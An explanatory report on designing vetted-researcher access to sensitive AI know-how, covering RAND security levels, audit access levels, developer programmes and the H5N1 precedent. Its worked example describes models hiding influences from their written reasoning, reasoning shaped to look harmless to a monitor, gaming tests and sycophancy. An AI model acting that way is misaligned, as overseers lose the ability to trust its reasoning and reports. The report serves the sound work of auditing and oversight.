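# Vetted-Researcher Access to Sensitive AI Know-How: How to Design and Judge a Scheme

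## What these schemes guard, and why outsiders ask to be let in

Vetted-researcher access is the practice of letting chosen outsiders study AI systems, or the methods behind them, that a company or government keeps from the public. Most of the organizations that grant access are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The outsiders are academic scientists, staff of non-profit evaluators and government experts. Some get an account on an unreleased model, and a few work inside the company.

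Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes its models much more capable for the same money. Outside scientists want to check how the method affects safety. Models trained this way might hide more of their reasoning, or learn to score well on tests without doing the task. The scientists need to know how the method works, but the developer won't publish it because competitors would copy it and a foreign government might too. As long as the method stays secret, only people who profit from it can judge its safety.

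### What counts as sensitive know-how

A method like that is sensitive know-how: techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems and that someone has reason to keep restricted. RAND, an American research organisation, published a long study of how to protect it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the term "algorithmic insights" and divide them by the stage at which they apply:

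- Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. Examples are a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data, or a "scaling law" that predicts how performance grows with size.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
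- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it, for instance by compressing it or by giving it tools.

The definition excludes raw datasets, computing hardware and anything already in textbooks. It also excludes model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a large file that anyone who has it can copy and run.

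A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model the same day, but only that model. Stolen know-how, such as a training method, doesn't provide a model to run, but a thief with the computing power, data and engineers can apply it to every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback. Stealing that technique before it was published would have given a thief no usable model, only an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models.

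Researchers estimate that advantage by measuring how fast better methods reduce the computing power ("compute") needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The RAND figure is that the compute needed for language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a roughly threefold reduction each year (2^(12/8)). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests and models on one scale, gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year. A developer using two-year-old methods would need about eight times the leader's compute at the older rate and thirty-six times at the newer one.

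Both numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold, and that better data may account for most of the gain. If so, the secrets most worth guarding may be methods for choosing and cleaning data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that many of the measured gains may result from growing compute, and that fewer separate inventions may lie behind them than the headline rate implies. In that case, a stolen method would be worth much more to a state with large data centres than to a small group.

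### How hard it is to guard

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties determine how hard a piece of know-how is to protect. The first is size, because a trick that fits in a few sentences is easier to take than a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, meaning how many employees need the knowledge to do their jobs. The third is the medium, since code, slides and memories leak in different ways. The fourth is observability, or how much an outsider can work out from the product alone. Rivals could see that "reasoning models" existed as soon as someone sold one, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no outward sign.

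How much a thief would want the knowledge also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism underlies the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, yet it is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

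This explains why weights are easier to secure than know-how. A company can keep a weight file on a few servers and ban it from laptops, but its researchers need know-how in their heads to do their work. The study lists 44 routes by which an adversary could acquire know-how, 38 of them from an earlier RAND report on weights. The six new ones mostly involve watching or talking to people, such as drawing an employee out in conversation, approaching former staff, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Participants in the study ranked such human intelligence work as the top threat. They also judged that amateurs could use several of the routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

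These judgements come from a small group of experts. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty participants, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts and scanned the literature. Most workshop participants came from security engineering, security leadership, hardware security or human intelligence. One had a background in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore better placed to judge how secrets get out than how secrecy harms science.

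From these judgements the study builds five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker and each including the measures below it.

| Level | Attack it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring of devices and networks |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
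| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords; an insider-threat programme; no personal devices |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state backing | Networks cut off from the internet; separate encryption keys for each compartment; limits on travel and publication |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Isolated, shielded buildings; cleared staff; nobody working in two top compartments |

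The central idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Up to level 3, a company can do this and still operate much like any other careful company. At level 4, employees must report certain relationships, work remotely only from approved addresses and submit publications for review. Level 5 bans remote work on the protected know-how, requires a security clearance or an equivalent check for access to certain insights, and may require some staff to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies would probably need government help to reach level 5, and even then they say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. The experts disagreed about whether it would be worth it. Those from conventional cybersecurity questioned the need for shielded rooms and acoustic dampening, while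 those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential.

The study follows one request through all the levels. A researcher on a company's data team wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. At level 1 she reads the recipe herself. At level 2 her manager asks on her behalf, and she receives a summary. At level 3 a colleague with access writes a sanitised summary and sends it through a logged channel. At level 4 two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark so that a leak could be traced to her. At level 5 she doesn't even know who works on the recipe. An outsider who wants to test the recipe's effect on safety begins with less trust than this employee, who has a plain business reason for asking, and needs more than a summary.

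### For and against restriction

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect a given insight against a given attacker. They take no position on which insights should be secret, and call the wider question of whether to spread or control such knowledge highly contested.

One reason to restrict this know-how is to prevent misuse. Post-training and inference techniques cost little to apply, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download, without paying for a full training run. Once published, a technique can't be taken back, even if it also makes a weapon easier to build. Another reason is to prevent theft by rival states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories' secrets could soon be worth as much to China as having ten to a hundred times more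 compute, and that thousands of people held them with hardly any background checks. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes how a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how its researchers design models, though the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. The argument for restriction is weakened by the fact that secrecy helps only until somebody else finds the same technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with far less compute, to show that clever methods can make up for scarce hardware. The same case suggests that a capable rival may not need to steal such methods.

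One argument against restriction is that it leaves developers' claims about their own technology unchecked. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The non-profit evaluator METR read that private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers who saw only the public version had little means of reaching that view. Restriction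 may also concentrate power. Aschenbrenner, who wanted secrecy, expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead of everyone else if they kept their secrets. Outsiders might not notice, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, because a system that speeds up AI research can be worth more to its owner in-house than on sale, so the most capable systems may never reach the public. The concern about power is still a forecast, and the evidence for unchecked claims is more solid.

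### Access to a model and access to know-how

Most existing schemes offer outsiders access only to a model's behaviour, meaning they can give the model tasks and observe what it does. This does not provide access to know-how, which means learning how the developer made the model.

A tester with an account on a model trained with the new training method might find that it deceives people more often than its predecessor did. She could not tell whether the method or a change in the data caused this, or whether the next, larger model would be worse. She also could not tell whether the developer had trained the model on tests like hers, which would make its good scores worthless. To find out, she would need training records, comparison runs that leave the method out, and conversations with the people who ran them. A higher access level (how much an outsider may see or change) helps somewhat. Weights,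 for example, can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, but they don't come with a record of what the developer tried, or why.

The risks to the host differ as well. A developer can log activity on the accounts it gives out and close them, but it can't take back a training recipe once a visitor has learned it. Sharing know-how therefore depends much more on choosing the right people beforehand and agreeing what they may say afterwards.

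Frontier developers acknowledge how little outsiders see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." But in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves of their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text before later training shapes its behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer noted that laboratories rarely share such data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A loss curve shows how quickly a developer is improving, but not how.

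The clearest exception so far is an arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore gives a METR team access much like an employee's and lets the team publish its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large result of this arrangement, reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the withheld items. A few outsiders have therefore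 seen a developer's own figures for algorithmic progress, which public studies put at anywhere from threefold to sixfold a year, but they may not disclose those figures.

The main designs differ in whom they let in, what those people see, and which party, called the vetting body, decides whom to admit. The table lists clearances as a design because governments use them as one, though other designs also include them.

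| Design | Who gets in | What they see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access programme | Researchers who apply or whom the developer invites | A model, through a controlled channel; usually its behaviour only | Usually the developer |
| National research resource | Mostly academics with approved projects | Shared computing, data and models; seldom a developer's know-how | A public agency |
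| Secure enclave | Named researchers with an approved project | Restricted material in a controlled room or computing environment; results leave only after a check | Whoever holds the material |
| Security clearance | People who pass a government background investigation | Classified information that their task requires | The government |
| Embedded assessor | Members of an outside organisation, such as METR's team at Anthropic | Internal systems, documents and staff, as far as the agreement allows | The developer, by agreement with the assessor's organisation |
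| Standing panel of cleared scientists | Scientists who hold clearances and serve over a long period | Briefings and documents on the questions put to them | The government for clearances; the panel or its sponsor for membership |

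## Settling what outsiders need to see

Before a host picks one of these designs, it needs to know which question the outsiders will answer. A tester can learn a lot about whether a model helps people build weapons just by giving the model tasks. But tasks alone won't settle whether a training method makes models hide their reasoning, because that is a question about know-how.

The usual rule is to write the question down and then grant the least access needed to answer it. Any further access adds risk without adding knowledge, while findings based on too little access are unreliable.

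### From structured access to a list of permissions

The idea grew out of arguments about releasing models. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, researchers began to take seriously the options between publishing a model and keeping it private. In 2022 Toby Shevlane defined one of these options, structured access, in which the developer controls how users interact with the system so that they can't do harm with it, on purpose or by accident, and can't escape the limits by modifying or copying it. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders send requests through an API, an interface for other people's programs.

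Shevlane's definition covers what users must not be able to do. To find out what researchers need to do, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted the ways of working with a model into five groups:

- Sampling means sending prompts and recording the outputs, sometimes with the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
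- Fine-tuning means training the model further, on the researcher's own data or towards a goal she defines.
- Inspecting means looking at the model's internals, such as its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).
- Modifying means changing those internals while the model runs, for example switching a part off to see what happens.
- "Meta" access covers what surrounds the model: training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and facts about the architecture and training procedure.

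Only "meta" access regularly includes know-how.

Access strongly influenced what people studied. Only one of the 18 papers by academics used a model that the researchers or their organisation had built. None of the 25 papers on interpretability (explaining how models work inside) relied on an API alone. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. Researchers who measured capabilities could do much of their work with sampling alone, but they expected to need more access as models improved.

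Bucknall and Trager recommended giving even the most trusted researchers only the minimum access their project requires, and suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could decide case by case. That advice is less dated than the taxonomy, which has no entry for reading the long reasoning that some models now write out before they answer. They collected their papers in April 2023, before developers sold such models.

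### Whether outputs are enough

Most outside testing has used "black-box" access, which means access to a model's outputs alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two more kinds of access. "White-box" access lets them inspect the model's internals and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access lets them see the developer's methods, code, data, documents and internal test results.

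They argue first that there are so many possible prompts that testers can try only a tiny share, picked by guesswork. Testers will probably miss a failure that needs a rare trigger. Testing a finite set of prompts can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its stated reasons often differ from the real ones.

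Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show what an auditor gains from access to internals. Suppose she wants to know whether a model treats conservative and liberal users differently. If she sees only outputs, she can collect conversations in which it doesn't. With access to internals, she can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment, because the model may not represent the user's politics at all. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so an auditor who can fine-tune can also find abilities that the model's refusals had hidden.

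*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box access. It defends such access as the minimum for an audit because it works on any kind of system, shows how the system would really behave, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This leaves open when an auditor needs more. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

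Developers' more serious objection is that deeper access increases the risk of theft and leaks. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method from its technical report. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) favour more access but point out that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

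Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use white-box tools without receiving the weights. The developer can run the auditors' analysis on its own servers, or give them a mock model to write and test their code on first. They add that developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know. Their reply is good for weights but weaker for know-how, because an auditor can't judge a training recipe without learning something about it.

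The evidence supports Casper and colleagues on the limits of testing only a model's outputs, but there is less proof of what access to its internals can show. Much of their evidence comes from image models and openly available language models, and they concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models. An audit of outputs can support the claim that a model failed in a particular way, but not the claim that it never does. Deeper access makes the second claim more credible without proving it.

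### Access levels and their risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to study it.

| Level | The model | Information | Working days |
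|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Prompts, outputs and written reasoning; versions from during training; versions without safety training | Topics in and out of the training data; standing instructions; the developer's statements about its own tests; how safeguards work | At least 20 |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Adds how the developer ran its tests, and deployment settings | At least 20 |
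| AL3 ("white-box") | Adds full access to internals, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data and how the developer prepared it; full internal test reports | More than 20 |

One kind of access doesn't make up for the lack of another. An evaluator who has the whole training dataset but can study only the model's outputs will struggle to find a hidden trigger, and documents are of little use without time to read them. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which was too short to meet AL1 regardless of what else Anthropic gave them. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today, though they found no company that had disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may go further.

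Researchers use the table's labels differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues place most of it in the grey box. An access agreement is therefore safer if it lists the permitted operations, such as "read the unedited reasoning" or "fine-tune on your own data", than if it only names a level.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, matches kinds of access to the dangers they bring. It draws on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google supported the project and, as a frontier developer, has a stake in how much access outsiders get, although the authors state that their views are not necessarily the company's.

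Their Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against seven categories of risk, with "weaponisation" as a further column for what an attacker might do next. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in the main text, and the matrix itself has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without this access. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

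| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
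| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The other two categories are stolen credentials and access that stays open after the authorised period, both of which make the rest worse.

The category that matters most for know-how is "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. Training data gets a "high" in this category because Hurel and colleagues group it with methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques, which they call "the blueprint". Reading a model's internals gets only a "medium". A visitor who studies training records may therefore put a company's methods at risk without touching the model, so controls on the weights won't stop her.

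The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper describes as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the incidents it cites didn't arise from outside evaluations. The matrix covers the dangers of access but not what a study loses without it. Every row contains at least one "medium", so a developer who consulted nothing else could find a reason to refuse any request. The matrix is more useful after the host has settled the research question, as a guide to the precautions needed for the access the study requires.

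### One question at each level

The earlier question was whether this training method makes a model hide its reasoning, meaning that the text the model writes before answering leaves out something that influenced the answer.

With AL1 access, a researcher could give the model a thousand multiple-choice questions, once unchanged and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. Whenever the hint changes the answer, she checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. Suppose the new model mentions the hint in 30% of those cases and its predecessor did so in 60%. She can report that the new model leaves this kind of influence out of its written reasoning more often, but she can't attribute the change to the training method, because the two models probably also differ in size and data. She also needs the unedited reasoning, since a summary might omit a hint that the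 model had mentioned. Charnock and colleagues include written reasoning in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues put the unedited version in AL2, so an agreement that specified only "AL1" could leave her without the text she needs for the experiment.

AL2 gives her output probabilities, which show how far the hint pushed the model towards B even when its answer stayed the same, so she needs fewer questions and can detect weaker effects. She can also fine-tune the model to see whether a little training brings mention of the hint back into the text, though she is still measuring only one finished model.

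With AL3 she can train a small classifier to detect the hint in the model's activations, and check whether it is still there while the model writes reasoning that doesn't mention it. A model can carry information without using it, so she suppresses the hint's signal and sees whether the answer changes back. If it does, she has good evidence that the hint drove the answer and that the written reasoning left it out, but she still doesn't know whether the training method is responsible.

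To find that out, she needs to compare models that differ only in the method. The developer could train one such pair, and ideally several, because results vary by chance from one training run to the next. The model families that Bucknall and Trager describe could be used for this. The researcher can run her AL1 test on models labelled A and B without knowing what the method is. If the model trained with it hides more in every pair, the method is the likely cause, provided that the developer has described the pairs truthfully. A host can therefore get a causal question about a secret method answered without revealing the method. The main drawback is cost, so the developer would probably use small models, and the result might not hold for large ones.

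The developer has to disclose the method itself once the researcher needs to check that the pairs differ only as claimed, or to explain the effect. For example, the rule that scored the model's answers during training may have penalised long reasoning, or it may have rewarded reasoning that looked harmless to an automated monitor. These faults would need different repairs, and she can't tell them apart without seeing the scoring rule and the training records. She would also need both to judge whether the problem is likely to grow in the next model. Casper and colleagues' comparison of audit techniques supports drawing the line here, because it lists evaluating methods as impossible even with full white-box access. AL3 doesn't clearly cover the method either, since its list includes data preparation and internal test reports but not the training procedure.

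Least access still applies. She needs the scoring rule and the relevant records, but not the data mixture or the tricks that make training cheaper. If the scoring rule is the valuable secret, the host has to trust her with it or accept that no outsider will know the cause.

### What developers offer now

The most widely available offer is credits, which pay for the use of models already on sale. OpenAI gives them for research on responsible deployment and AI's effects on society. Anthropic gives them for safety and alignment research, but excludes nonpublic and experimental models. A separate Anthropic programme offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, though it limits biology and chemistry projects to Opus-class models because of possible misuse. Credits help academics who can't afford thousands of test runs, but they don't let anyone see more of a model than a paying customer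 can.

Fewer people get access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to build new tests for its next models or demonstrate how those models could cause serious harm, but applications closed in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company also gives selected testing organisations early versions of models, in some cases with fewer safeguards or with direct access to the models' written reasoning. These organisations sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve what they publish.

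Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors the details of its method and collecting their criticisms, and changed its procedure as a result. The method was for testing a model's worst case rather than building a better model, so it was probably less valuable to competitors than a training recipe. Still, this is a good example of access that fits the question, because the assessors had to judge whether the method was sound and OpenAI showed them the method itself.

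Anthropic has also tried sharing usage data. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through a privacy-preserving tool. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

Project Glasswing has a different purpose, which is to help chosen organisations repair their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by late May. In June the company added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic,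 and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company consulted the US government, among others, but presented the choice of partners as its own, unlike a customer list that a government has to approve.

Individual security teams can apply to a related scheme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each giving access to the company's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks on security work.

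| Programme | Who chooses | What outsiders see | Know-how disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The developer, from applications | Models already on sale | None |
| Early access for safety testing (closed) | OpenAI, from applications | Behaviour of unreleased models | None announced |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | OpenAI, by agreement | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards or with written reasoning | A testing method, in the case of gpt-oss |
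| Usage-data pilot | Anthropic, by agreement | Analyses of users' conversations | None announced |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, by the harm an attack could do | Behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview | Tools for finding vulnerabilities, on request; no training methods announced |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, from applications | Behaviour of capable models with fewer blocks | None announced |

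The developer decides whom to admit in all of these programmes. The researcher in the example could run her hint test if OpenAI accepted her as an assessor and let her read the reasoning. None of the programmes routinely offers matched pairs of models or training records. She would need access closer to that of METR's embedded assessors at Anthropic to get those.

### Signs of a wrong choice

Access was too shallow if the conclusion depends on something the researchers couldn't see. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's behaviour by its training on human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the model had never had that training. A reader can often spot this problem by comparing a report's claims with the access it describes. For example, testers who only sent prompts don't have the evidence to declare a training method safe. Readers can't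 make this comparison if the report doesn't describe the access, which is why Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose both their access and their methods.

A developer offering assurances instead of evidence is another warning sign. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The statement is better than nothing, but an evaluator can't check it without seeing those results.

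Meta made the opposite mistake with its LLaMA model, giving broad access by default. In February 2023 the company distributed the model to approved outside researchers but, as Hurel and colleagues note, didn't restrict access to the underlying data and software or to the model itself. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A researcher who only wanted to test the model's answers received the same files as one who needed to study its internals.

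The same mistake can show up earlier, in a scheme's paperwork, when the application form doesn't ask for a research question, everyone admitted gets identical permissions, or accounts stay open after the project ends. A host can catch most of this before granting any access by asking the researchers to list each claim they hope to make and the permission it depends on. The host should then drop any permission that no claim needs. If a claim has no permission to support it, the researchers need more access or a narrower claim.

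## Choosing who does the vetting

Once the researcher has listed the permissions she needs, someone has to decide whether to grant them. The vetting body could be the developer, a government agency, an independent regulator or intermediary, or a group of scientists who choose their peers. It must judge whether she is competent to do the study and whether she will follow the rules about what she learns.

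| Vetting body | What it knows | What it wants | Whom it tends to exclude | What a refused applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own systems, and which details are secret | Useful findings, few leaks, little embarrassment | Critics, strangers, people whose questions don't fit its priorities | Usually no more than apply again |
| Government agency | Threats from other states; applicants' records | National security and often national advantage | Foreigners and people with foreign ties | Whatever the law of the country provides |
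| Independent regulator or intermediary | The rules, and what earlier applicants asked for | Decisions that survive a legal challenge | People without an institution and its lawyers behind them | Ask for a review, and possibly go to court |
| Scientists choosing peers | Who does good work in the field | Able colleagues | Newcomers, other disciplines, people outside their network | Very little, since there may be no application process |

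Some of these entries are inferences from each body's position. The evidence is best for developers and regulators.

### The developer

The developer is the obvious candidate because it knows what its secrets are and can tell whether a technical request makes sense. But it has the least reason to admit the people most likely to find something wrong. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) looked at six companies and interviewed researchers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They concluded that controlling access lets developers favour research that matches their priorities or threatens their business less.

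Their examples are less serious than that conclusion suggests. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later recruited more widely. Inflection brought in outside testers for bioengineering because it considered that field high-risk. Neither case shows a company turning away a critic, and a company can reasonably start with the danger it fears most. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite other researchers' "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get into its programmes. Outsiders can't easily test that impression, because several companies reveal little about how they select people.

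When a developer refuses a researcher access, the researcher usually has no recourse. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers had an adequate appeals process even for researchers whose accounts they had suspended. They recommended that companies give reasons, have independent reviewers hear appeals, guarantee response times and publish the criteria and outcomes. The same steps would suit refused applications.

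### A government agency, and the bird flu papers

A government can learn things about an applicant that a company can't, for instance through a background investigation. It can use that power by granting clearances or approving a company's list of partners. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has argued that the risks to trade secrets and privacy make some vetting necessary. Its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) recommends vetting researchers before they see certain parts of an AI system but doesn't say who should do it. But a government agency that vets researchers may want its country's companies to stay ahead, and it will probably be wary of foreign scientists even when the research question concerns their countries just as much.

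In 2011, the United States tried to restrict dangerous research to selected readers. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for how flu spreads in humans. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

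The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board valued the warning that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but thought the specific findings would enable others to make a strain that spread between mammals. In December 2011 it therefore recommended publishing the papers without the details that could be misused. People who needed those details to protect public health would have to get them some other way.

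This plan required a list of recipients and someone with the authority to draw it up, and neither existed. In a statement on 30 December, listed by title in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, the World Health Organization (WHO) expressed concern that the research could undermine a pandemic preparedness framework agreed earlier that year. Under that framework, countries share virus samples and expect to benefit from what others learn from them. In February 2012 the WHO convened experts to discuss, among other things, who should have access to the findings. They concluded that a system for sharing the details only with selected people would be too hard to create and regulate quickly, and that partial publication wasn't workable for these two papers.

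NSABB wrote that controlled access raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues". One of the laboratories was Dutch, and many of the officials with the strongest need for the details worked in countries where H5N1 was endemic, so an American advisory board had no authority over them. The list of recipients would also have been long, because watching for dangerous mutations requires laboratories in many countries. Each would have needed the details, and any of them could have passed the details on.

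The authors presented unpublished data at the WHO meeting and then revised their papers. On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board met again in closed session, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials monitor the virus and choose strains for vaccines. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health, and would cooperate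 less. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain and that his paper could be misused right away. They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

The lack of a way to choose recipients therefore doesn't explain the reversal by itself. But it meant the board couldn't opt to share the methods only with selected people, and had to choose between publishing them for everyone and withholding them from people who might need them. Both the majority and the dissenters said there was a critical need for a way to share such information selectively.

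The host of an AI scheme should therefore set up the vetting body, and give it legal authority, before there is anything urgent to share. It should also expect experts to disagree. Eighteen people with the same papers and briefing split two to one over whether a text was dangerous, and a panel judging a training method would probably be at least as divided.

The flu case differs from AI in two ways. First, the flu scientists wanted to publish, so when nobody could choose the recipients, everyone got the methods. Frontier developers want to keep their methods secret, so the same failure would leave outsiders with nothing, and a developer that dislikes a vetting scheme can let the negotiations drag on. The second difference makes vetting easier for AI. Flu laboratories needed to know the mutations, but the public can benefit from a finding that a training method makes models hide their reasoning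 without knowing the method itself. A few researchers could study the method and report the answer, so the list of recipients could be short.

### An independent regulator: Europe's vetted researchers

The European Union has national regulators vet researchers, though for access to data from online platforms, not AI know-how. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give "vetted researchers" access to non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, and how well the companies reduce them.

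The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure. Each applicant must:

- show that she belongs to a research organisation
- declare that she is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project
- commit to making her results publicly available free of charge.

The application must also disclose the project's funding, describe the data and the planned research, and justify why the researchers need that data for that period. It must identify the risks to privacy, security and confidentiality and say how the team will control them.

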